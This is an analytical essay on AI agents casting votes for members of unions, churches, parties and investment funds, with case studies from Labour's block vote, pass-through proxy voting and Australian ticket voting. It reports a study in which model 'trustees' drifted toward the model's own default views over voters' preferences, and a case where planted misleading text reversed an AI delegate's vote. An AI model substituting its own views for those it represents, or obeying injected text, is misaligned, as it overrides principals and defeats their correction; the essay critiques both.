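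The agent is weakest as a representative in how closely it resembles the members. An agent that votes for teachers has never taught a class or lived on a starting salary. It doesn't reflect their range of opinions either. If 60% of teachers favour a deal and 40% oppose it, an agent that takes one position for everyone leaves out the 40%. A committee of 20 members drawn by lot would probably resemble the membership more closely.

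Whether the agent acts for the new teacher depends on how one measures the teacher's interests. Some theorists go by what people say they want, while others use an objective standard. By that standard, the executive could argue that accepting the deal is in the teacher's interest, whatever the teacher thinks, because a strike would fail.

An agent can also come to represent people who never appointed it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes informal representatives, who have that role because an audience treats them as speaking for a group. If journalists began to quote the statements of a Catholic association's agent as "the Catholic view", the agent would become, to some degree, an informal representative even of Catholics who had never heard of it.

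### Judging an agent by the outcome

Pitkin's senses of representation are hard to measure. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose a more exact test in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They count a digital representative as successful if the decision procedure gives an equivalent outcome when the agent takes the person's place. The agent can use different words from the person, as long as the differences don't affect the outcome.

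In simplified form, the test compares a group of real participants with one in which agents replace some or all of them:

gap = max |*V*(people) − *V*(agents)|

Here *V* is the expected value of the final outcome to the participants. The maximum runs over all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes that the tester wants to cover. A perfect representative has a gap of zero.

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on records of 1,662 discussions among groups of three to five people in Britain. In each discussion, the participants wrote opinions on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion weights, to write the criticism in a participant's place. They then tested the models on people and questions that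 weren't in the training data.

In a discussion about a tax on wealth above £10 million, a participant supported the tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. After training, the larger model's output included both points, whereas before training it had expressed doubt that the tax would help at all.

When trained models wrote the criticism, the participants' agreement with the revised statements, as estimated by a separate model, fell little or not at all. Untrained models did significantly worse. No people checked these estimates. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

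These agents had an easier task than a group agent would, because each one received the person's own opinion on the question and only had to predict how that person would react to a draft. A group agent votes for members who may have expressed no opinion. In a side result more relevant to group agents, giving a model the participant's demographic profile, including religion and the party they last voted for, helped much less than giving it their answers to other questions. So a person's group membership seems to be a poor substitute for their own answers.

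An agent can also meet the definition while casting votes that members didn't want. Suppose 1,000 members would split 700 to 300 in favour of a new clubhouse. An agent that casts all 1,000 votes in favour gets the same result under majority rule, so it passes the test even though it reversed 300 votes. It fails if the tester adds a procedure that requires a 75% majority, because its votes approve a clubhouse that the members' own votes would have rejected. But no procedure that only counts votes can detect an agent that swaps the votes of two members who disagree.

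In the experiment, replacing one participant's criticism made fairly little difference, whichever model wrote the replacement, because the mediator tended to ignore criticism that stood out from the rest. If a procedure ignores a lone dissenter, an agent can misstate the dissenter's view and still produce the right outcome. The definition also leaves out authorisation and accountability, so an agent that nobody appointed and nobody can dismiss could still get a perfect score.

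### How far members depart from doctrine

An agent that votes by doctrine reliably gives the outcome the members want only if most of them agree with the doctrine. In the Catholic Church, many don't. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports a survey of 1,787 US Catholics from February 2025:

| The Church should... | All Catholics | Weekly Mass attenders |
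| --- | --- | --- |
| allow birth control | 84% | 72% |
| allow IVF | 83% | 71% |
| allow women to become deacons | 68% | 54% |
| allow priests to marry | 63% | 49% |
| ordain women as priests | 59% | 41% |

The right-hand column may be the better guide for a Catholic association, whose members are probably more devout than Catholics in general. If so, an agent would represent most members by voting against women priests, but not by voting against birth control. The survey asked what the Church should allow, which isn't quite the same as how people would vote. National Catholic Reporter's *US Catholics support progressive policies on 'culture war' issues, new study finds* gives similar results on questions closer to a public ballot: 59% of US Catholics want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and 70% support same-sex marriage.

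Catholics can disagree with one teaching and still want the Church to keep its teachings in general. In the Pew survey, 53% of weekly attenders thought the Church should stick to its traditional teachings even if that makes it smaller, and 72% wanted it to allow birth control, so at least a quarter of weekly attenders gave both answers. Some of these people may see birth control as an exception. Others might be content for a church's agent to follow the Catechism even where they disagree with it.

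The gap can be just as wide in unions. The Spectator's *Why union members turned their backs on Labour* (2026) reports a JL Partners poll, published in June 2026, that found Labour and the right-wing party Reform UK tied at 28% among British union members. Reform led Labour by 36% to 30% in Unite and by 31% to 22% in the GMB, two big unions affiliated to Labour. If the GMB's agent followed this affiliation and recommended Labour to everyone, it would match the preference of fewer than a quarter of the members.

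Labour Hub's *Poll of Union Members Rings Another Alarm* (2026) points out that the sample was only just over 1,000 people from eleven unions, so the figures for a single union are uncertain. If 200 of them belonged to Unite, for example, the margin of error on Reform's six-point lead there would be about 11 points. Labour was also more popular among union members than among the public. Even so, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the lack of a Labour majority in either union.

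Leaders sometimes respond to such a gap by staying neutral. In 2024 the Teamsters, an American union with 1.3 million members, released an electronic poll in which members preferred Donald Trump to Kamala Harris by 59.6% to 34%. Cyprus Mail's *Teamsters will not endorse Trump or Harris in US presidential race* (2024) reports that the union then endorsed neither, although it had endorsed every Democratic presidential candidate since 2000. An agent that had learned from the union's recent endorsements would probably have chosen Harris. If it had instead cast every member's vote for the poll's winner, it would have voted for Trump even on behalf of the third who preferred Harris.

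### The arithmetic of a bloc vote

Suppose two groups vote on a joint measure. Group A has 1,000 members, of whom 550 are in favour. Group B has 900 members, all against.

| | Group A | Group B | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloc votes | 1,000 for | 900 against | 1,000–900 | Passes |
| Votes split in proportion | 550 for, 450 against | 900 against | 550–1,350 | Fails |

The bloc votes pass the measure, though only 550 of the 1,900 people (29%) support it. If Group A's agent splits its votes to match its members' views, the measure fails.

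Support could be even lower. Group A's agent needs only 501 supporters, or 26% of everyone, to cast all 1,000 votes in favour. When two blocs each follow their own majority, a measure needs the support of at least a quarter of people to pass. Extra layers of voting lower this minimum. If a union's members decide how their branch votes, branches decide for their region and regions decide for the union, about an eighth of the members can determine the union's vote. This assumes that a bare majority is enough at each level and that the units are equal in size.

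An agent bound to a charter can vote without any minimum level of support among the members. If Group A's charter requires a yes, the agent casts 1,000 votes in favour even if every member is against. This could happen even in a group whose members wrote the charter themselves, for example through the discursive dilemma.

Splitting the votes has problems too. The agent has to know how the members are divided. Suppose Group B had only 90 members, all against. The measure should then pass by 550 to 540. If Group A's agent polled 100 of its members and found 52% in favour, it would cast 520 votes for and 480 against, and the measure would fail by 520 to 570. The agent would also not need its charter, since it would only be passing on poll results.

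The problem is more serious when the agent casts default votes for members who don't vote. Suppose 100 members of Group A vote, splitting 55 to 45, and the agent divides the other 900 votes in the same ratio. The balance within the group stays the same, but the group has ten times as much weight against Group B. This is hard to justify unless the 900 silent members think like the 100 who voted.

Bloc votes can help a group bargain with outsiders. A union that accepts or rejects an employer's offer as one body can bargain harder than one whose members each decide alone, and members may think that worth sometimes being outvoted within the union. This benefit doesn't apply to a ballot on the group's own affairs, where a bloc vote replaces the ballot with the agent's decision.

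### The Labour Party's block vote

Britain's Labour Party used block votes for most of the twentieth century. Affiliated unions had about 90% of the votes at its annual conference.

Labour's deputy leadership contest in 1981 shows how a union's vote could differ from its members' preferences. The largest union, the TGWU, consulted its members beforehand. Denis Healey was the first choice of 767 branches, Tony Benn of 362 and John Silkin of 340. Seven of the union's ten regions also favoured Healey. But the union's executive recommended Benn, on the grounds that most of the largest regions preferred him. The delegates then cast the union's 1.25 million votes for Silkin in the first round and Benn in the second. These figures come from the Conservative Research Department's *Labour, Liberal and SDP Conferences 1981* (1981). The department worked for Labour's main opponent, but took the branch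 figures from *The Times*.

Healey won anyway, by 50.43% to 49.57%. The unions had 40% of the vote in this contest, and the TGWU had roughly a fifth of the unions' share, judging by votes cast on other motions at the conference. Its block was therefore worth about eight percentage points. Had the union split its votes by branch, Healey would have won by roughly 55% to 45%, even if every branch that preferred Silkin had switched to Benn. The estimate is rough because branches varied in size.

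By the early 1990s the block vote had few defenders. *John Smith's settlement?* (Wickham-Jones, 2016) cites a survey in which over 70% of party members thought it brought Labour into disrepute. In another poll, only 7% of Labour-leaning trade unionists wanted to keep it. The block vote also let a few delegates control many votes. *Union buries chance of backing for PR system* (Clement, 1993) reports that when the TGWU decided in 1993 to oppose proportional representation, ten delegates could have swung its million votes the other way.

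Labour first cut the unions' share of conference votes from 90% to 70% and raised the local parties' share from 10% to 30%, according to The Independent's *Union leaders toe the line on block vote cut*. Since 1996 the unions have had half the votes, according to New Socialist's *Labour’s ‘Contentious Alliance’ at Conference*. In 1993 the conference also agreed that union members would vote individually for the party leader, and that local parties would choose parliamentary candidates by "one member, one vote".

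The 1993 reform passed by only 47.5% to 44.4%, partly because some unions departed from their earlier decisions. Over the summer, the conferences of the shop workers' union USDAW, the public employees' union NUPE and the communication workers' union UCW had all rejected one member, one vote. By the autumn, all three had switched to supporting the party leader, John Smith. Three agents bound to the summer decisions would have voted against the reform and very probably defeated it. The party leadership had also put the change in the same motion as all-women shortlists, which some of the opposing unions wanted. An agent would have had to rank the two, and might have found no basis for doing so in its union's conference decisions.

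Wickham-Jones also describes an argument over an alternative plan to give ordinary union members a vote. These members paid a political levy to support the party, often without thinking about it, and some voted for other parties. One TGWU official warned that writing to all of them "could be the kiss of death for the political levy". A group that runs a voting agent could have the same reason to avoid contacting its members, since its bloc is largest when nobody opts out.

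After the reform, members' own votes counted in leadership elections. In 2010 Ed Miliband won with the help of 47,439 votes from members of Unite and 18,128 from members of the GMB, the New Statesman reports. But unions continued to vote as blocs on policy. At the 2021 conference, over 80% of local party delegates supported proportional representation, while 95% of the union vote opposed it, according to The Political Quarterly. If each group held half the vote, the proposal would have had about 42% support. The conference backed proportional representation a year later, after several unions changed their policies.

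Defenders of the block vote argued that it kept the party stable, and a 1994 conference vote gives them some support. Against the leadership's wishes, the conference passed a resolution in favour of Clause IV, the party's old commitment to common ownership, by 50.9% to 49.1%. Local parties supported the resolution, while unions opposed it overall. The Independent pointed out that the leadership would have won narrowly if the unions had still had 90% of the votes. So blocs can hold back a party's activists, though whether that is good depends on whether the activists are right.

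### Delegates and trustees

The union leaders who changed their minds in 1993 acted more like *trustees*, who vote as they judge best for the people they represent, than like *delegates*, who vote as those people would. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He told them that their wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative also owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". The voters could still remove him, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when it became obvious that he would lose.

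Burke saw Parliament as deliberating for the whole nation, and deliberation is pointless if every member arrives with orders. A group's agent fits badly into such an assembly because the group wants it to hold firm under pressure, and an agent that resists pressure to give up a bad position might also resist a good argument against it.

Some constitutions follow Burke's view. Germany's Basic Law provides that members of the Bundestag are not bound by orders or instructions and answer only to their conscience. France's constitution declares any binding mandate void, and Italy and Spain have similar rules. Parties in these countries can still put strong pressure on their lawmakers, for example by refusing to renominate them. But if a German lawmaker promised to vote however the party's AI agent decided, nobody could enforce the promise.

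These rules apply to legislators, but the law on proxies often requires the opposite. Under Britain's Companies Act, a proxy at a company meeting must follow the instructions of the member who appointed them. So a group agent that votes in an association is closer to a legal proxy than to a member of parliament, and it would need a special reason to override a member's instructions.

Pitkin thought both sides of the debate were partly right. A representative has to be able to act independently, but shouldn't be in serious and lasting conflict with the people represented. By this standard, a church's agent could sometimes vote against the members' wishes. But if the agent opposed birth control on every ballot for a membership like the one Pew surveyed, the conflict would be serious and lasting.

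### An experiment with both roles

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote in both roles. They first used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters, each with a biography. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the six scores for each option:

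*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. In a second version, the model gave each option just one short-term and one long-term score.

Whoever sets *α* can decide the vote without changing any of the model's estimates. For example, a voter might lose from a carbon tax at first and gain from it later. Over six successive periods, a yes scores 40, 50, 60, 60, 60 and 60, and a no scores 55, 50, 50, 45, 45 and 45. If the future counts in full (*α* = 1), yes wins by 330 to 290. If *α* is 0.3, no wins by about 76 to 63.

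On contested proposals, the trustees moved towards the model's default position. As delegates, the four models voted in line with their defaults 57% to 65% of the time. As trustees that gave most weight to the long term, they did so 72% to 83% of the time. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The size of the shift depended heavily on the voter:

| Voters | Delegate matches model's default | Trustee matches model's default |
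| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models also treated voters more alike as trustees, putting Republicans and Democrats 24 points apart, compared with 73 as delegates. A conservative church that asked its agent to do what was best for the members might therefore get much the same votes as a progressive one.

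On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, the trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues count this shift as an advantage of trustees. But the models' default positions matched the experts' view on all five subjects, so the same pull towards the default could explain it. On tariffs, GPT-4o mini moved away from the experts, agreeing with them 64% of the time as a delegate but only 3% as a trustee, and its answers varied with the wording of the proposal.

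No real voters took part, so the study can't show whether the delegates predicted people's votes correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. The models are also well behind current ones. On contested proposals, the two larger models moved further towards their defaults than the smaller ones, so newer models won't necessarily avoid this problem. But the trustees had no charter to follow, and a clear one would probably have limited this shift.

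### Which role a source text implies

Like a trustee, an agent bound to a scripture can vote against the members' wishes, but it isn't supposed to use its own judgment, so it is neither a pure delegate nor a pure trustee. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld splits the distinction between delegates and trustees into three questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment it relies on, and how far it responds to penalties. A church's agent relies on the text and the people who interpret it, rather than on its own judgment or the members'.

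Burke's idea of an interest fits such an agent quite well. Pitkin explains that Burke believed interests exist apart from the people who have them, so a member of parliament could represent the agricultural interest rather than the interests of farmers. Birmingham elected no members of its own, but Burke thought Bristol's members could represent it because both were trading cities. In the same way, an agent bound to the Catechism could be said to represent Catholicism. Describing its votes as the votes of Catholics would be misleading, and a group that publishes the totals should make this clear.

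Some groups exist to serve a cause rather than their members. The vegetarian society aims to end the killing of animals for food, and members presumably joined for the animals' sake. If its agent acted as a trustee for the members, it might vote to spend the society's money on cheaper holidays for them. The agent of such a group should serve the cause, and members who no longer believe in it have a good reason to leave.

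A manifesto is closer to a set of instructions, in which the party promises voters certain policies. An agent that carries out these promises is a delegate, but it follows the wishes that the people who approved the manifesto had at the time. It may be a poor delegate for current members, as it would have been for the German Greens after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Union charters often contain both kinds of clause. "No two-tier pay" is an instruction, and the agent only has to recognise a two-tier deal. "Advance the interests of members" makes the agent a trustee, because it has to judge whether the new teacher would be better off with the pay deal or a strike. The pull that Fulay and colleagues found would probably do the most harm with this second kind of clause. A union could reduce the risk by leaving such clauses out of the agent's instructions and having members vote themselves on the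 ballots those clauses would decide.

The text alone can't show which role the members want the agent to play. A Catholic who disagrees with the Church on birth control could still want the Church's agent to uphold the teaching, while another who shares that opinion could object if it did. A group could find out by asking each member how they would have voted on past ballots and whether the agent should have followed their preference or the text.

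## How members choose, correct and leave an agent

Some members might be happy for an agent to follow the group's text even where they disagree with it. For that to count as valid consent to a proxy, four conditions should hold:

1. The member knows the value set the agent follows.
2. The member has an alternative, such as another agent or an ordinary vote.
3. The member can override the agent on any single ballot.
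4. The member can leave the agent at a cost they can bear.

If one of these is missing, the others can be worthless. A member who has read the charter and may leave at any time still can't stop a vote they never hear about.

Members can't realistically be expected to know all of a group's teachings before they consent to an agent. Few Catholics, for example, have read all 2,865 numbered paragraphs of the Catechism. Showing new members how the agent would have voted on the last ten ballots would be more useful, starting with the votes most likely to surprise them. The conditions for consent also matter more as the agent gains power. An agent that only recommends how to vote needs hardly any consent, since the member still has to vote.

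### Why membership isn't enough

Many people enter a religion as infants, when they can't know its teachings or choose another. Staying on as an adult could count as a kind of consent, but the philosopher David Hume objected to a similar argument about government in 1748. He compared people who supposedly consent to a government by not emigrating to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving a church is rarely that bad, but people who leave can lose their friends, their marriage or their children's school place. Amish communities often shun baptised members who leave.

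Parties do better because people join as adults, the manifesto is public, and leaving can be as easy as cancelling a payment. But someone who joined over housing policy may not have thought about the party's line on fishing quotas. Unions are harder to judge because many workers join for legal help and protection at work. If a workplace recognises only one union, a member who dislikes its politics can't get the same protection from another.

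Membership alone doesn't amount to consent to the agent. A group can largely solve the problem of exit by letting members leave the agent without leaving the group. A Catholic who switches off the parish association's agent is still a Catholic and can still vote in the association's ballots. This also avoids a problem that the economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970, in which the members who care most about a group's decline leave and the group stops hearing their complaints. Members who leave only the agent can still complain to the group.

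Overriding the agent is easy only if it is private. If the parish council can see who overrode the agent on a motion about same-sex couples, some members will let the agent's vote stand even though they disagree with it. An outside body should probably hold the members' settings and give the council only the vote totals. Laws against religious pressure on voters may deter threats, but they can't do much about pressure from disappointed relatives.

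### Ready-made voting policies for investors

Shareholder voting is the closest working example. An index fund owns shares in hundreds of companies, and the fund's manager normally votes those shares at company meetings. With *pass-through voting*, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of voting guidelines, and the fund divides its votes to match. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026).

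At the fund company Vanguard, investors log in and choose one of five policies. The choice then applies to their share of every participating fund. Vanguard (2026) reports what they picked, weighted by the amount of money each investor holds:

| Policy | How it votes | Share of selections, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company Board-Aligned | As each company's board recommends | 38% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | By the fund's own guidelines on long-term returns | 28% |
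| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Against environmental and social proposals unless they directly bring in revenue | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | By an adviser's view that more disclosure on environmental, social and governance issues can reduce risk | 12% |
| Mirror Voting | In the same proportions as other shareholders | 1% |

The options on offer affect what people choose. The Egan-Jones policy received 23% of selections in 2025, the first year Vanguard offered it. Investors who would have preferred it in 2024 had to choose something else, and presumably some investors today would also prefer a policy that isn't offered. If a group offers its members three versions of an agent, some members will probably want one that isn't among them.

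Weighting by money also underrepresents some opinions. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Younger investors usually have less money, so counting each person equally, as most associations do, would probably give the ESG policy more than 12%.

Vanguard has no faith-based policy, but BlackRock, another large fund manager, offers two Catholic ones, written by the advisory firms Glass Lewis and ISS. It also offers two "Taft-Hartley" policies, named after the American law that governs pension funds run jointly by unions and employers. These four policies are probably the closest products on the market to a group agent for a church or a union. Their link to the group can be loose, though, since the two Catholic policies come from competing commercial firms and an investor who wants to vote as a Catholic has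 to choose between them.

### How many investors choose

Participation at Vanguard rose from 82,000 investors with $9 billion in 2025 to 507,000 with $151 billion in 2026. Much of the growth came from opening the programme to more people. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that new funds would double the number of eligible investors to about 20 million. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* gives the number as nearly 22 million, so about 2.3% of eligible investors take part. These participants hold about 4% of the eligible money. The participation figures overstate demand for a different policy, because 28% of selections, by value, were for the policy the fund would have followed anyway.

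People say they want more influence than this. Almazora also reports a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, in which 85% thought it important for fund managers to consider their preferences and 55% were strongly interested in programmes of this kind, though saying so in a survey takes little effort. BlackRock's programme has a much higher uptake, at $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion eligible in June 2026, or 23%. But it began with large institutions, which often have staff to handle voting. Members of a parish or a union branch are more like Vanguard's ordinary investors, so nearly all of them will probably keep whatever setting the group gives them.

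Some people counted as participants haven't made a choice themselves. Nearly 80 sponsors of retirement plans, which cover more than a million people, use Vanguard's programme. If the sponsor picks the policy, an employee may be voting with the board without knowing it. A union that joined a scheme on behalf of its members would put them in the same position.

Of the four conditions, these programmes best meet the one on exit, since investors can change policy at any time without losing anything. They do less well on knowledge. Vanguard warns that three of its five policies depend on someone's judgment, so the votes may not match what an investor expected. The ordinary version has no override, because investors choose a policy rather than individual votes.

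The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) assumes that an investment adviser may vote for a client if their contract gives the adviser broad discretion and doesn't mention voting. In guidance issued on December 1, 2026, the SEC allowed advisers to stop voting, or to vote only on certain matters, if they disclose this fully and the client gives informed consent. So a client must knowingly agree to have the adviser vote less, but can give it authority to vote on everything by signing a contract that never mentions voting. The opposite rule would be safer for a group agent. A membership form that didn't mention the agent would then give it no authority to vote.

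### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Some companies now let individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every meeting. The SEC's staff cleared the first such programme for Exxon Mobil in September 2025, and others for Goldman Sachs and Tesla a year later (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Any company can now copy Tesla's version.

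Exxon's safeguards are a good model for much of what a group agent would need. Shareholders can cancel their standing voting instruction or override it on any proposal. They get an annual reminder and still receive all the voting papers, according to Mondaq's *Exxon Mobil Introduces Investor Voting Program to Increase Retail Participation*. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025) adds that those who enrol for all matters get an extra reminder before a contested board election or certain major transactions, when an automatic vote could do the most damage.

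The programme is weakest on alternatives, because shareholders can only enrol to vote with the board. They can still cast their own votes or not vote at all, but they can't enrol to vote for, say, tighter limits on executive pay if the board opposes them. The activist investor James McRitchie calls this "blatantly one-sided" and wants shareholders to be able to set instructions based on their own priorities. In October 2026 the SEC's staff replied that companies don't have to offer that. Companies may, with some restrictions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, which could one day include those of a church or a union.

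A 2025 vote at Goldman shows why the missing alternative matters. About a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. So of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted in favour, 25 against and 25 not at all. If every shareholder who didn't vote had enrolled, those last 25 would have been voted in favour, and the opposition would have fallen from a third of the votes to a quarter without anyone changing their mind. Real enrolment would be much lower, and Hunter reports that such programmes saw little use in 2026.

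Goldman also plans to promote its programme to current employees and former partners, who together own more than 7.6% of its stock. An employee might reasonably wonder whether anyone at work will notice if they decline. Members of a small congregation could have the same worry when their minister asks them to sign up for the congregation's agent.

### Proxy IQ and the end of Glass Lewis's house policy

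For decades, fund managers have relied on ISS and Glass Lewis to tell them how to vote. In a January speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), the SEC official in charge of investment management, criticised such firms as a "small oligopoly" that can influence companies without owning a share.

JPMorgan's asset-management business has replaced outside proxy advisers with an AI platform called Proxy IQ for votes at US companies. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that a company memo described JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to do without outside advisers for these votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. So it advises the people who vote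 and doesn't hold anyone's proxy.

Proxy IQ may let JPMorgan stop relying on ISS's opinions, but it doesn't by itself give JPMorgan's clients more control. The clients didn't write its principles, and nothing in these descriptions suggests that each client can change them. Similarly, a denomination that replaced its outside consultants with an agent it built itself would give its leaders a new adviser without necessarily giving its members more control.

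The SEC's staff seems comfortable with using AI to advise on votes but not to cast them. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports the view of Daly, the SEC's investment management director, that systems that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment. He also wants training, human oversight, transparency and auditable systems, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*. A firm could meet all of these duties to its clients and still give them no way to correct a vote.

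In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would end its benchmark recommendations, the single house view it had offered for decades, as ThinkAdvisor reported. It is due to finish replacing them with a range of perspectives and custom policies in 2027. ISS said it would keep advising investors who want its recommendations. More policies mean better alternatives, but someone has to choose among them, and judging by Vanguard's figures, most people probably won't.

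### An AI representative for each shareholder

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes training an agent on each investor's own views. Its example is an investor who supports most climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry they work in. No policy on a menu of five will fit this investor, and voting on each proposal separately would mean casting hundreds of votes a year.

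The agent would start from questions about the investor's background and views, preferably including open questions about reasons. For each proposal it would estimate the probability that the investor would vote yes. The fund would then add these up, weighted by money:

support = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p* is the estimated probability that an investor would vote yes, and *v* is that investor's share of the fund. The proposal doesn't specify whether to use the probabilities as they are or to round each one to a yes or a no first, and this can change the result. Suppose three investors hold equal shares and the agents estimate probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Rounding gives two yes votes out of three, or 67% support, so a fund that follows the majority would vote yes. Without rounding, support is 40% and the fund would vote no.

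After each vote, investors would receive a notice of the decision and the reasons for it. They could then correct a misreading, add context or report that they had changed their minds. But a correction made after the vote can improve only later votes, so a group agent should send its notice before the count.

Under the proposal, such agents might also eventually vote as the investor would after studying the issue properly. This is attractive because few people have time to read a 60-page proxy statement. But it makes the agent's mistakes almost impossible to correct, because the agent can answer any objection by saying that the investor would agree with the vote if they were better informed. Investors should at least be able to turn this feature off.

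Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore have proposed investor assemblies as a cheaper way to get informed judgment. About 150 randomly chosen shareholders would hear from experts, discuss the trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund. Landemore also co-wrote the proposal for AI representatives, which treats assemblies as a possible complement to them. An assembly suits a church or union fairly well, because members would write the guidelines together and the agent would only apply them. Members who weren't in the assembly would still need a way to override the agent.

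Nobody had tested the AI representatives on real investors when the proposal for them appeared. It calls them "incorruptible", which is too strong. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall got a personal agent to reverse its vote in about ten minutes by planting misleading text in the proposal it was voting on. Hall wants developers to warn users when small changes in wording alter a recommendation. Members could then check only the votes that are sensitive to wording.

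### Delegates in blockchain organisations

Blockchain organisations, often called DAOs, already let members who hold voting tokens assign their votes to a delegate's account without giving up the tokens. The delegate can be a person or a program. Members can usually take their votes back in minutes for a small fee.

Overriding a single vote is often harder than leaving. Many of these systems record who holds which votes when voting on a proposal opens. A member who then discovers that the delegate plans to vote against their wishes is too late, because taking the votes back affects only later proposals. Some systems do let a member's own vote replace the delegate's. That is the better rule for a group agent, because being able to leave easily doesn't help a member who wants to stop one particular vote.

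Hall mentions that the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for such organisations, but reports no votes by them. The project is therefore evidence of demand for AI delegates, but not yet of how well they perform. Votes on dividing a treasury among rival projects would test a delegate better than votes on routine software updates. Votes in these organisations are usually public, so once a delegate has a record, anyone can compare it with the instructions that members gave. Few churches or unions could allow that comparison without exposing how individuals voted.

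### Australia's group voting tickets

For three decades, Australia had something like a default vote in its Senate elections. Senate voters rank candidates, and if a voter's first choice is eliminated, the vote moves to the next. From 1984, voters could either number every candidate or write a single "1" above a line on the ballot paper to adopt the full ranking their chosen party had registered, called a *group voting ticket*. Well over 90% of voters used the single "1".

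Parties traded rankings on these tickets, sometimes with parties their own supporters would have avoided. In 2004 Labor's ticket in Victoria ranked Family First, a socially conservative party, above the Greens. This helped Family First win a Senate seat there with about 1.9% of first preferences. Many Labor voters had therefore helped elect a Family First senator, most of them probably without knowing it.

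In 2013 Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a Senate seat in Victoria with about 0.5% of first preferences. Small parties had agreed to rank each other highly, so as each one was eliminated, its votes passed to another until they reached Muir. A seat required about 14.3% of the vote, so roughly 96% of the votes he needed had to come from people who had put another party first.

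In the 2013 Australian Senate election in Victoria, a voter who wanted to change a single preference on a party's ticket had to number all 97 candidates, and too many mistakes would make the ballot invalid. The tickets were public, voters had many parties to choose from, and anyone could reject a ticket, but an override that takes this much work is of little practical use. Members should be able to change one vote or one ranking without changing the agent's other settings.

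Australia's Parliament abolished the tickets in 2016. The ballot paper now asks people who vote above the line to number at least six parties in their own order. Parties still hand out leaflets with a suggested order, but the voter has to copy it onto the paper, so parties in effect now recommend a vote instead of casting a default one.

Victoria still used group voting tickets for its upper house at the 2022 state election, after every other Australian parliament had abolished them. In 2024, a state parliamentary committee recommended that Victoria abolish them too. Parties that win seats through a default have little reason to give it up, and the leaders of a group with a voting agent could be just as slow to change a default that benefits them.

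A party's ticket could include a deal that made no sense given its platform, whereas an agent bound to a published charter should refuse such a deal. Members would still need to check that it had refused.

### Personal agents in a Stanford class

A personal agent learns what each person wants instead of following the party's ticket. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class in which 30 undergraduates built such agents. The students first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used as a test. They then spent a class session explaining their views to an AI model. The system saved each student's explanations in a file and put the file in the prompt of that student's agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards.

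On average the agents matched their students on 62% of the proposals, and two of them matched on all ten. According to the article, the chance of two perfect scores from coin-flipping agents is about 1 in 4,600. Coin-flipping is a weak comparison, though, because the agents averaged 62%. If each of 30 agents had a 62% chance of matching on each proposal, two or more would get perfect scores about 3% of the time. So some agents were probably better than others, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the 1 in 4,600 figure suggests.

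The 62% is also hard to interpret without the score of an agent that knew nothing about its student and voted by the model's defaults. Students themselves might not have given all the same answers if they had voted again a week later.

The two students with perfect scores used different methods. One answered about twenty questions, noticed that they kept returning to subjects the agent already understood, and asked for ten quick questions that it expected her to find difficult. The other had the agent argue with him and summarise what it was learning as they went. Both methods are plausible, but two successes out of 30 are too few to show that either works.

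After ten questions, another student asked the agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters he hadn't discussed. It suggested that he wanted transparency but not restrictions. He agreed, although he had never put it that way. A union member could ask the union's agent the same questions before trusting it with a vote.

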